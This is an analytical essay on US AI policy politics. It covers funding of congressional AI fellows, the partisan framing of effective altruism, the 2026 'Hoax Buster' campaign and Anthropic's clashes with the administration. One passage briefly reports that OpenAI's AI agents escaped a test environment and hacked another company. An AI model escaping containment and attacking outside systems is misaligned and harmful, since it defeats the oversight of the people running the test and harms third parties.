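Politico's evidence of access was strong. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* found a Horizon fellow in each of those three senators' offices. A fourth fellow had come straight from OpenAI to work for Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing regime for advanced AI. Photographs showed two of the fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI. Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that fellows would be "drafting legislation".

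The article had less evidence that the fellows influenced policy. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Young's office said that its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI, and an aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said that its fellow had worked largely on policy under the CHIPS and Science Act. The article's clearest example of someone pressing a specific rule on Congress was Jeff Alstott, a RAND Corporation researcher who was not a Horizon fellow. He wrote a proposal for licensing AI developers, claimed to have shared it with about 40 congressional staff of both parties, and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. That same month, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for research on AI risks. RAND said that the draft was unfinished and that the money had not affected its recommendations.

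Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said that they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But Politico also noted that Open Philanthropy had said in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, Open Philanthropy asked for ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. The document therefore does not prove that applicants were screened for their beliefs, though it suggests who the founders expected to apply.

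In 2023 this criticism came from the left, if from either side, and the critics Politico quoted were not complaining about Democrats. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. She also thought that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, because few other companies could meet its terms. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". The civil-society groups organising a rival briefing in Congress included the American Civil Liberties Union and Public Citizen.

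Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship pursued no policy goals, that its fellows disagreed about existential risk, and that Horizon did not steer them towards particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the organisation had played no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows, even while incubating the programme. He denied any financial motive and argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies while leaving start-ups alone. Whether they would do so depends on where a law sets its threshold, not on the fellowship.

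Stretton described the fellows as staff whom the AI industry was inserting into Congress, a description that fits the AAAS group better than Horizon. Moskovitz held a stake in Anthropic, but he pledged to put any returns into philanthropy. His interest in AI policy was real and openly stated, and it came mainly from conviction. It seems fair to ask for disclosure of that interest. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for it and suggested imagining a pro-Israel lobby that paid for foreign policy staff through an arm's-length foundation.

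### The conservative retelling

The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, summarised Politico's article and called Open Philanthropy "left-wing" in its first sentence. Most of the rest followed Politico closely, but the summary added that Moskovitz and Tuna give overwhelmingly to Democrats and that their foundations support left-wing causes. It also cut the worry about present-day harms to a single sentence and dropped Raji's argument about licensing. These small edits turned a complaint about interests, which could trouble readers in either party, into one about party loyalty. The summary still reported that two of Schumer's three lieutenants with a Horizon fellow were Republicans.

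A later article, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, focused on effective altruism and barely mentioned party. Its main example was a Republican, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, who had hosted a Horizon fellow and then introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Many effective altruists favour export controls on chips, but so do national security hawks, as the article acknowledged. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had played any part in the bill.

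The Washington Examiner also reported that Horizon had placed fellows in nine Republican congressional offices and six Democratic ones, which is evidence against the idea that Horizon is a Democratic operation. Horizon told the paper that its fellows and donors span the ideological spectrum. The placements show that fellows work in both parties' offices, but not how they vote or what they believe, and a determined critic could still interpret the Republican placements as infiltration.

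### Have fellows changed policy?

Nobody appears to have shown that placing fellows moves policy toward their funders' priorities. The Banks example doesn't show this, because offices already interested in AI are the most likely to ask for an AI fellow, so a bill that follows a placement may not be a result of it. Some fellows have worked on matters that their funder cares about. According to Horizon's own profile of one fellow, she supported export controls while at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, but the committee may have wanted that work from whoever held the post.

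Horizon's matching process would allow a better test. Since most fellows receive several offers, some offices make an offer to a fellow who then chooses another host. A researcher could compare the bills, amendments and hearing questions of those offices with those of the offices that got their fellow, before and after the placement. Both groups wanted an AI specialist, which removes much of the difference in prior interest. With about 15 congressional offices, the comparison would detect only a large effect. Drafts and emails might be more informative if they showed that a fellow had proposed a provision the member had not been looking for.

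Founders Pledge, which advises donors on where to give, interviewed fellows and people in policy for *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, the only outside evaluation of the programme. It recommends Horizon to donors, but it did not examine legislation and judged it too early to be confident even about the effect on fellows' careers.

Fellows could also have influence without changing anyone's position. An office with a biosecurity specialist will probably spend more time on biosecurity. Horizon can truthfully say that it takes no policy positions and still affect what Congress pays attention to by choosing which technologies to staff. This was more or less Raji's fear, and it is harder to rebut than the charge of smuggling in legislation. The same concern applies equally to fellowships in health or space policy.

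### Who would advise Congress otherwise?

Congress had its own technical advisers until the 1990s, when Republicans abolished the Office of Technology Assessment. Created in 1972, the office produced some 750 reports under a politically balanced board and cost $22 million a year at the end. Zach Graves of FAI estimates that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. A science team at the Government Accountability Office, which has grown to more than 100 staff, now does part of the office's old job. Recruits are also scarce, with fewer than 1 percent of new AI doctoral graduates entering public service, according to an estimate in Stanford HAI's *Tech Ethics & Policy*.

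Companies fill the gap. Moore founded TechCongress after he had to settle a congressman's position on a cybersecurity bill and could find nobody in Congress to answer his questions, so he asked a large technology company. Industry now makes such help easy to get:

- A nonprofit stacked with lobbyists for AI companies has taken senior aides to San Francisco, Los Angeles and London, as Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026) found in travel disclosures.
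- Another flew a dozen aides to Austin to meet Google, Nvidia and other companies that want Congress to override state AI laws. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reports that the guests included staff of the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force.
- The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists working on AI in 2025 and Microsoft had 63, by the count in Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026). Horizon has placed a little over 100 fellows in its whole existence.

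None of this makes Horizon's fellows disinterested. They also stay in the office after a lobbyist would have to leave, and may see drafts that no lobbyist sees. But removing them would leave most offices more dependent on companies with a direct financial stake. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, sees private fellowships as broadly positive, but asks in Transformer why Congress does not hire the experts itself. One reason may be that Congress struggles to keep them. By Moore's figures, two-thirds of his fellows wanted to stay in Congress, and fewer than a third could.

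### Fellowships for conservatives

Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), says that technical talent is scarce throughout Congress, especially on the right. To address this, FAI trains people who already work in Republican offices. Its *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* takes 20 people for eight weeks of lunches, dinners and a weekend retreat, covering subjects from chips and energy to children's safety. Each fellow writes a two-page memo and may receive $1,500 if their employer's ethics office allows it.

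The course's alumni include staff of Senators Josh Hawley, Cynthia Lummis and Todd Young, the general counsel of the Senate Commerce Committee and a senior counsellor in the Executive Office of the President. The Foundation for American Innovation is advertising what appears to be the same course for winter 2027 under the name *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship*, and lists Palantir's chief technology officer among the speakers.

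FAI does not name a funder for either version, but it has received money from Open Philanthropy, the donor whose fellows conservative outlets attacked. Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation AI Safety Policy Advocacy* records a $552,500 grant for policy research and advocacy to improve AI safety. It is unknown whether any of the grant paid for the fellowship.

The AI Policy Leadership Network, for more senior policymakers, has a closer link. FAI co-sponsors the network, which offers dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Horizon says in a job advertisement in Mediabistro's *Program Director Talent* that it launched the network. Neither organization has published a separate list of the network's donors, but because Horizon backs it, some of the money likely comes from Good Ventures.

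The two organisations also share people. Charlie Mlcek, who took FAI's course in summer 2025, works on AI for the House Energy and Commerce Committee as a Horizon fellow, according to Washington and Lee University's *W&L Outcomes*. A Republican staffer may well trust a course with "conservative" in its name more than one from Horizon, but that trust could easily be lost if it depended on not knowing about the shared funding. Taking the course evidently doesn't commit anyone to the funders' views, though. Its alumni include Aiden Buzzetti, president of the Bull Moose Project, whose report attacks the whole AI safety network.

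### Journalists and online creators

Critics make the same argument about the media. Newsroom editors control the work of the reporters whom Tarbell pays, much as a senator's staff control the work of Horizon's fellows, but in both cases the funder has helped decide that someone will do that work. Reporters' work is public, so a critic could compare funded and unfunded coverage of the same events, which is impossible with advice given inside a Senate office. The concern is stronger when a sponsor pays an online creator for a particular video, as ControlAI did with SciShow, because the sponsor then has a say in the subject. The same concern applies on the other side to the offers made to influencers on behalf of Build American AI.

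## How did "doomer" and "effective altruist" become partisan charges?

In 2023, an attack on effective altruists in Washington did not reveal the attacker's party. The critics Politico quoted that year worked on bias and civil rights, and they leaned left if they leaned either way. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who now helps fund Leading the Future, attacked supporters of AI regulation in his June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, dividing them into "Baptists", who sincerely believed in the danger, and "bootleggers", who expected to profit from the rules. Andreessen wanted few rules of any kind, while the civil-rights critics wanted more rules of a different kind, but both suspected that laws about catastrophe would benefit a few companies.

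The suspicion became government policy when Trump returned to office. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". According to The Business Times' *Which AI camp has Trump's ear now?*, the new administration treated talk of safety as a euphemism for censorship or as a company's attempt to shut out rivals. The second charge repeated Andreessen's bootlegger argument. The first drew on an older Republican grievance against technology companies that had little to do with extinction.

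### Sacks, Clark and Krishnan in October 2025

In an October 2025 essay, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described AI as "more akin to something grown than something made", meaning that developers are producing powerful systems they don't fully understand. David Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping regulation to serve a regulated firm or industry at the public's expense. Whether the laws Anthropic supports would favour the company is a separate question from whether Clark believed what he wrote.

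Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were sincere. Liron Shapira, a commentator who thinks AI is extremely dangerous, also thought they were sincere, but he argued that Anthropic benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can work on, and that its building AI makes it acceptable for everyone else to do the same. People who want far stricter limits than Anthropic does can therefore also accuse it of self-interest.

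Sacks's first accusation was not partisan. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, added the party element within days, when he shared one of Sacks's posts. According to Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, Krishnan argued that the effective altruism and AI safety lobby had traditionally allied itself with the left and was angry at losing influence. He also accused safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country".

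Krishnan was partly right. Effective altruists do lean left, and Trump had repealed Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, so a loss of influence is plausible. But "traditionally" overstates the case, because some of the movement's sharpest critics two years earlier were on the left.

Reid Hoffman then called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Sacks could have made the obvious objection that Hoffman's venture capital firm had invested in the company, but he instead called Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump". Amodei tried to answer in Republican terms, publishing a statement that agreed with Vance that the country should maximise the uses of AI that help people, such as medical breakthroughs, and minimise the harmful ones.

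### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

The next month Sacks widened his target from one company to hundreds of organisations. His phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" copies President Eisenhower's "military-industrial complex", an alliance with a stake in keeping a threat alive. The charge included the $1 billion count and cast Sam Bankman-Fried, a convicted fraudster, as the villain. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), Sacks also includes former Biden officials in the complex, which ties it to the Democratic Party.

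The phrase is effective because it also applies to future warnings. A listener who accepts it expects to hear warnings whether or not AI is dangerous, so he learns almost nothing from the next one.

An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that the organization supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks. The student Matthew Adelstein argued that a risk doesn't become less serious because some wealthy people take it seriously. He is right, but his point doesn't settle whether the money has made the public more worried.

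By May 2026 the suspicion extended to Trump's own supporters. More than 60 figures loyal to him, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed a letter from a group called Humans First that asked Trump to examine and approve the most powerful new models before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that some Trump allies wondered whether the group was "astroturf", a fake grassroots campaign, because effective altruists had played a role in its origins. A reader who suspects that the same donors are behind the letter will discount Bannon's signature, which should otherwise have been a strong endorsement against interest.

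### What prompted the September 2026 campaign

In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a post on X, warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The conservative blogger DataRepublican puts the post's views at 170 million in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*. Right-wing influencers soon asked whether the whole episode was a campaign, and those who traced the money repeatedly found links to effective altruism.

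On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him that weekend.

Leading Democrats had already taken up the subject. Barack Obama told a fundraiser on 10 September that AI should move to the centre of the Democratic agenda, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). Hillary Clinton said the next day that AI was becoming "too dangerous" to let partisanship paralyse Washington. Clinton was asking for cooperation, but her name and Obama's are party cues regardless of the request. A Republican who followed the news could have linked AI safety to Democrats before Trump posted anything.

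Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast meanwhile suggested that the backlash was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation. According to Basu, they linked it to both election season and the growing threat from open-source AI. An election-season plot would help Democrats, but a plot against open-source AI would help companies that charge for their models, including Musk's.

On Monday 14 September Trump declared himself the "Hoax Buster" and accused Democrats of stoking panic about AI. He also wrote that the people warning about AI were the same ones who had warned about climate change. He said the public would soon find out that they worked for people who did not have the country's interests at heart, according to Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026). For Republicans who had never thought about AI, the climate comparison tied it to an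 issue on which most of them had already taken a side.

That day Trump also called Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, during a live interview at the podcast's summit in Los Angeles. Over speakerphone, Trump assured an audience of thousands that "the robots will not be taking over".

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X over an image of Trump saluting, with a promise that the United States would remain "AI DOMINANT". It also pledged that the country would "NEVER be an effective-altruist country". According to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026), Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*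 (Gold, 2026), published by Semafor on 17 September, covers the effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

Officials had practical reasons for the campaign. They feared losing ground to China and worried that a slowdown would hurt a stock market lifted by AI shares, according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also had his own quarrel with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for some purposes. He accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to strong-arm the armed forces.

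The slogan sets effective altruism against the nation without mentioning Democrats, and the reader learns which side to take from the picture of Trump. This approach suited a movement that few Americans knew anything about, because the administration could introduce and define it at the same time.

Trump ally Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data company Palantir, offered a more substantial argument. He compared AI safety with Marxism-Leninism, as ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) reports. He argued that both movements claim privileged knowledge of the future and conclude that an enlightened few must restrain everyone else for their own good. The comparison is overblown, since a testing law passed by Congress would not put an enlightened few in charge. But the worry about unelected experts would be just as valid whichever party effective altruists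 supported.

### The memo about Dario Amodei

In the week of 21 September, a memo attacking effective altruism began to circulate inside the White House. Axios's *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a Trump political adviser who does not work for the White House wrote it. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report carried by Khaleej Times, later called it "a White House memo". The Axios account is better because its reporters had the document and AFP offered no evidence about who wrote it. The memo is therefore evidence of what Trump's political circle wanted him to think, but not that his staff commissioned it or adopted it as policy.

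The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it put foreigners before citizens and "shrimp over families". The shrimp phrase refers to a debate in the movement about whether farmed shrimp can suffer. The memo also listed abortion, veganism and civil-rights protections for "digital minds", and mentioned Bankman-Fried.

Amodei was its central figure, and the adviser named him as one of the people who built the movement's network. A passage headed "The Anthropic knot" covered his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and her husband, Holden Karnofsky, who used to lead Open Philanthropy.

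Those connections exist. Scribner cites *Time*'s finding that Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to effective altruism, and AFP describes Amodei as a figure from the movement's early days. Amodei says he is not a member, and Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not "identify with that terminology", but they reject the label more than they dispute the history. The rest of the memo is guilt by association, since its author did not directly tie Amodei to abortion, veganism or rights for machines.

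Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy foil in the midterm campaign because of his politics and his focus on safety. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all called for slowing down as well. Musk had been one of the Republicans' largest donors in 2024, so attacking him as a Democrat would have made no sense.

Dislike of effective altruism extends beyond Trump's circle. One Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company told Axios that the movement's beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous.

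### Profit, party and manufactured fear

Speakers in this dispute move between three accusations, often within one post:

- The warnings serve a company's profits.
- The warnings serve the Democratic Party.
- Someone has manufactured the public's worry.

Each charge needs different evidence. A company's motives show in the rules it asks for and what those rules would cost its rivals. Service to a party would show in money, staff or coordination with campaigns. To show that worry about AI is manufactured, a critic has to explain where ordinary people's opinions came from.

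The profit accusation is popular in Congress. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported that Republicans there dismissed the warnings as a money grab and distrusted the largest AI companies. Sacks gave the accusation a new form in September 2026, when he told the AI companies to stop pretending that their wish to slow down was "purely altruistic" when they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He also accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law so they could form a cartel, and of seeking an approval process that would replace liability.

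This is a serious point about motive, and it undercuts the idea of a hoax, because a company fears liability for a cyberattack only if it thinks its product could help cause one. Sacks even wrote that he would support a company that slowed down because its unreleased models were frightening. On his account, the executives may be selfish, but the danger they describe is real and could cost them money.

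Trump's version conflicts with the accusation that Anthropic wants the rules for profit. His question about industry leaders assumed that the rules would drive their companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy", as quoted in Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* (2026). Rules that would bankrupt Anthropic wouldn't make it money by protecting it from competitors.

Trump's premise fits the party accusation better, because a loyal Democrat might accept ruinous rules for the sake of the party. But anyone making that accusation has to explain Musk, and why Altman, who met Trump at the Republican midterm convention that same month, would damage his own company to help Democrats.

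Anthropic could be pursuing both profit and party if it expects Democrats to win and then pass laws in its favour, but this strategy has hurt the company so far. The Pentagon tried to label it a security risk, and the government temporarily banned one of its more advanced models. A firm that cared only about profit would have strong reasons to stay on good terms with the party in power, particularly with a stock market listing ahead. It should also soften its warnings when they start to lose it government business. A partisan would not soften them, but neither would a sincere believer, so persistence alone cannot prove partisanship.

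### Have effective altruists manufactured public worry?

Few Americans had heard of effective altruism when Sacks blamed it for their distrust of AI. In Rethink Priorities' *Wave 2 of Pulse*, a survey of about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025, 12 percent claimed to know the term, but the researchers estimated that only 1 to 2 percent did. The previous wave, *Pulse 2024*, found almost the same.

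People overstate their familiarity in such surveys. YouGov reported in 2023 that 22 percent of Americans were familiar with effective altruism. Moss (2023), in *Are 1-in-5 Americans familiar with EA?*, called that figure exceptionally unlikely to be true. Rethink Priorities is close to the movement, but in early 2025 it had little reason to understate how well known the movement was.

Worry about AI is far more widespread than awareness of effective altruism. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults taken from 13 to 15 September 2026, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity (the sum of figures reported in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity*, 2026). Even if all of the 12 percent who claimed to know effective altruism were among the worried, 51 percent of adults would be worried without having heard of it. Awareness has surely risen since the campaign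 began, though no later survey of it seems to exist. It would have to reach at least 63 percent for everyone who worries to know the movement.

This rules out the idea that people worry because they follow effective altruism. It doesn't rule out Sacks's claim, because a viewer can absorb a message from a sponsored video without knowing who paid for it. About 69 percent of Americans had followed news of the companies' calls for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and some people in that news have ties to effective altruism.

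The public's specific fears are more informative. In an October 2026 poll, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 percent a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 33 percent a high risk of it causing human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Extinction, the danger most closely associated with effective-altruist donors, worried far fewer people than job losses, which those donors have mostly left to others. Hacking is harder to classify because the donors do fund work on AI security, but the public had also just learned that OpenAI's agents had hacked a company, an incident the donors did not arrange.

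The best case for Sacks concerns the third of Americans who see a high risk of extinction. Few people would have arrived at that idea unaided, and effective altruists spent years developing and publicising it. Critics have also found real organising:

- *The organisers.* A group called Irreplaceable launched on 28 August 2026 and offered $2,000 a week to organisers of student walkouts. It names no donors, and one of its strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*.
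- *The open letter.* In July, 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a call for the government to slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits helped to organise it, and The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* traces both to the movement through past jobs, donations and funders.

The Stanford Review calls this a "premeditated effort". Its evidence shows that people with ties to effective altruism helped run a petition, which is ordinary advocacy. The evidence does not show that the signatories were insincere or that donors gave instructions. Irreplaceable began too late to have caused the distrust that Sacks complained about in 2025.

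Mint's *Upset about data centres?* reports that, for weeks before Trump's posts, technology leaders had instead suggested that China, or perhaps socialists, stood behind the movement against AI data centres. China would be an unlikely partner for effective altruists, many of whom want to keep advanced chips out of the country.

There is no sign yet that the administration's campaign has reduced public worry about AI, as exposing the source should do if the worry was manufactured. There is also little evidence that the campaign backfired. Forlini observes that anti-AI feeling seems to have grown since it began, and cites the Politico poll, but that poll started the day before Trump's posts, so it cannot show their effect. The Straits Times reports that the share of Americans who think AI harms society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent by 20 September. In a sample of 1,277, a change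 of that size could be chance, or it could reflect Coxon's and Amodei's warnings, which came in the same weeks.

### How effective altruists and Republicans have replied

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, has been conciliatory. He told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", and he welcomed the attention as a chance to explain them. He also said it would be wrong to equate effective altruism with AI safety, because global health has received much more money than AI safety for many years. Coefficient Giving's record up to early 2025 supports this, but the billion it plans for AI in 2026 will make the point harder to argue.

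Others at the movement's New York conference in October denied that it was a single bloc. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, thinks it is good that the movement has no leader or spokesperson. He conceded that, as a result, "sometimes the story doesn't get told". The administration had given its own account of the movement in September.

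Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at the conference, defended the work on AI safety by saying that without its pioneers nobody would take the issue seriously today. Sacks could cite the same claim to support his own view. They disagree about whether the pioneers discovered a danger or invented one, and a list of donors can't resolve that disagreement.

The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, at first took the Pentagon's slogan for satire. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he asks how a government that created a Department of Government Efficiency can object to effectiveness. He adds that Alan Turing raised the possibility of machines taking control in the 1950s, long before the donors existed. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an *Economist* editorial reprinted in the *Hindustan Times*, is more critical of the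 movement but complains that its opponents would rather "play the nerd than the ball". It credits effective altruists with predicting AI's rapid progress but agrees with the critics that the movement reaches some odd conclusions.

Many Republicans have rejected the word "hoax". More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the broadcaster MS NOW that they take AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working with Democrats on a bill against the most catastrophic risks, including AI-assisted biological weapons. In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed independent government auditors inside AI companies and a federal "kill switch" for emergencies.

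These Republicans disagreed with Trump about the danger but were not defending effective altruists. A senator can back Thune's bill and still think effective altruism is a cult. Voters also seem to separate the two. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in mid-September that views on AI did not closely follow party, though in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to call the risks "very serious". The more immediate obstacle to Obernolte's bill was Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, who controls what reaches the House floor. He said he wanted models to be safe but ruled out a moratorium because China would overtake the United States.

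## Is Anthropic seeking regulatory capture, and why is it seen as a Democratic company?

Trump's allies accuse Anthropic of being a Democratic company and of seeking regulatory capture through laws that would shut out its competitors. Either accusation could be true without the other, because a company's people can support either party whether or not the company gains from the laws it backs.

### Staff and donations

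Anthropic's leaders have tried to distance the company from effective altruism. Curi and Caputo report that Amanda Askell, an early employee who helps write the principles behind its Claude models, calls the movement "not a theme of the organization". Besides objecting to effective altruism, White House officials and their allies think Anthropic employs too many Biden-era liberals, Democrats and "strange Californians". When Anthropic staff asked about a meeting between Dario Amodei and Trump, officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird" for the president.

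David Sacks has attacked Anthropic for hiring the "Biden AI team", according to MRC Free Speech America, a conservative site. One such hire is Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council. He is now Anthropic's head of national security, the title he used in his Senate testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025). Amodei replied to such complaints in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), writing that Anthropic, like every major AI company, had hired from both parties and that its advisory council included senior former Trump officials. He gave no numbers, so it is hard to judge the balance between the parties.

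The donations lean Democratic more clearly. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations from Anthropic employees to federal campaigns by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000 in total and over $12,500 per donor on average. The employees' favoured candidates appear to include Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, Democrats who support stricter AI rules. Employees also gave more than $64,000 to Massachusetts candidates and committees while the state's lawmakers were considering AI safety rules (Beale, 2026, *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*).

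Days before the November 2026 election, Anthropic itself gave $900,000 to California Democratic committees and voter-turnout efforts, so its defence that employees donate as private citizens doesn't cover this money. Attack of the Fanboy's *Anthropic's $900,000 California Democrats donation explained* (2026), which relays a New York Post report, lists $525,000 for the state party, $150,000 for an independent turnout group and $45,000 for each of five county organisations. A party spokeswoman said the money would help elect Democrats "up and down the ballot" and defeat a ballot measure that Trump backed. Democrats govern California, so any company that wants influence over AI law there has a reason to give to them, but a Republican who reads the spokeswoman's statement is unlikely to look for that explanation.

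Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown recently began giving to Republican causes, according to *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026). Anthropic's gift to Public First Action helps candidates in both parties.

### Surveillance, weapons and the courts

Anthropic and the administration disagreed about policy before their dispute over military use. In 2025 Amodei urged the White House to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, calling it "too blunt". He did not attend Trump's dinner for technology executives that September, and the company had reportedly refused to let federal law enforcement use its models for domestic surveillance, according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. His opposition to the ban was hardly partisan, since the Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1.

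The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic asked for exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. After talks failed in February 2026, Trump ordered the company off federal systems and OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI reaches Pentagon agreement as Trump orders Anthropic off federal systems*. The government also declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two statutes. This allowed it to stop contractors from using the company's products, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

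Anthropic challenged both declarations, with opposite results. In August a federal judge in California called one of them "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter Claude to refuse national-security work.

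The full court may overturn that ruling. On 18 November the administration asked it not to rehear the case, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because since 2018 the court has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive.

The dispute made Anthropic an opponent of Trump, which isn't the same as being Democratic. Its supporters in court include former national security officials and Catholic theologians (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A Trump-aligned think tank backed the Pentagon, citing Anthropic's own warnings about advanced AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Those warnings can therefore hurt Anthropic even with people who take them seriously.

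### Cooperation with the administration

Anthropic had worked closely with the same government. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and the company offered Claude to federal agencies for $1. By October Claude was running on classified networks through partners such as Palantir.

The company also supported much of Trump's AI Action Plan. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, it praised faster permits for data centres, federal use of AI and stronger safety testing, while asking for strict export controls and disclosure rules. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* reports that the White House used the statement as evidence of support for the plan. Amodei sided with the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley on chip exports.

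In April 2026, even after the break, the White House was seeking wider access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public over safety concerns. The White House described a meeting with Amodei as "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

On 29 September, four days after the D.C. Circuit ruled against his company, Amodei signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The other signatories were Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Each company agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable.

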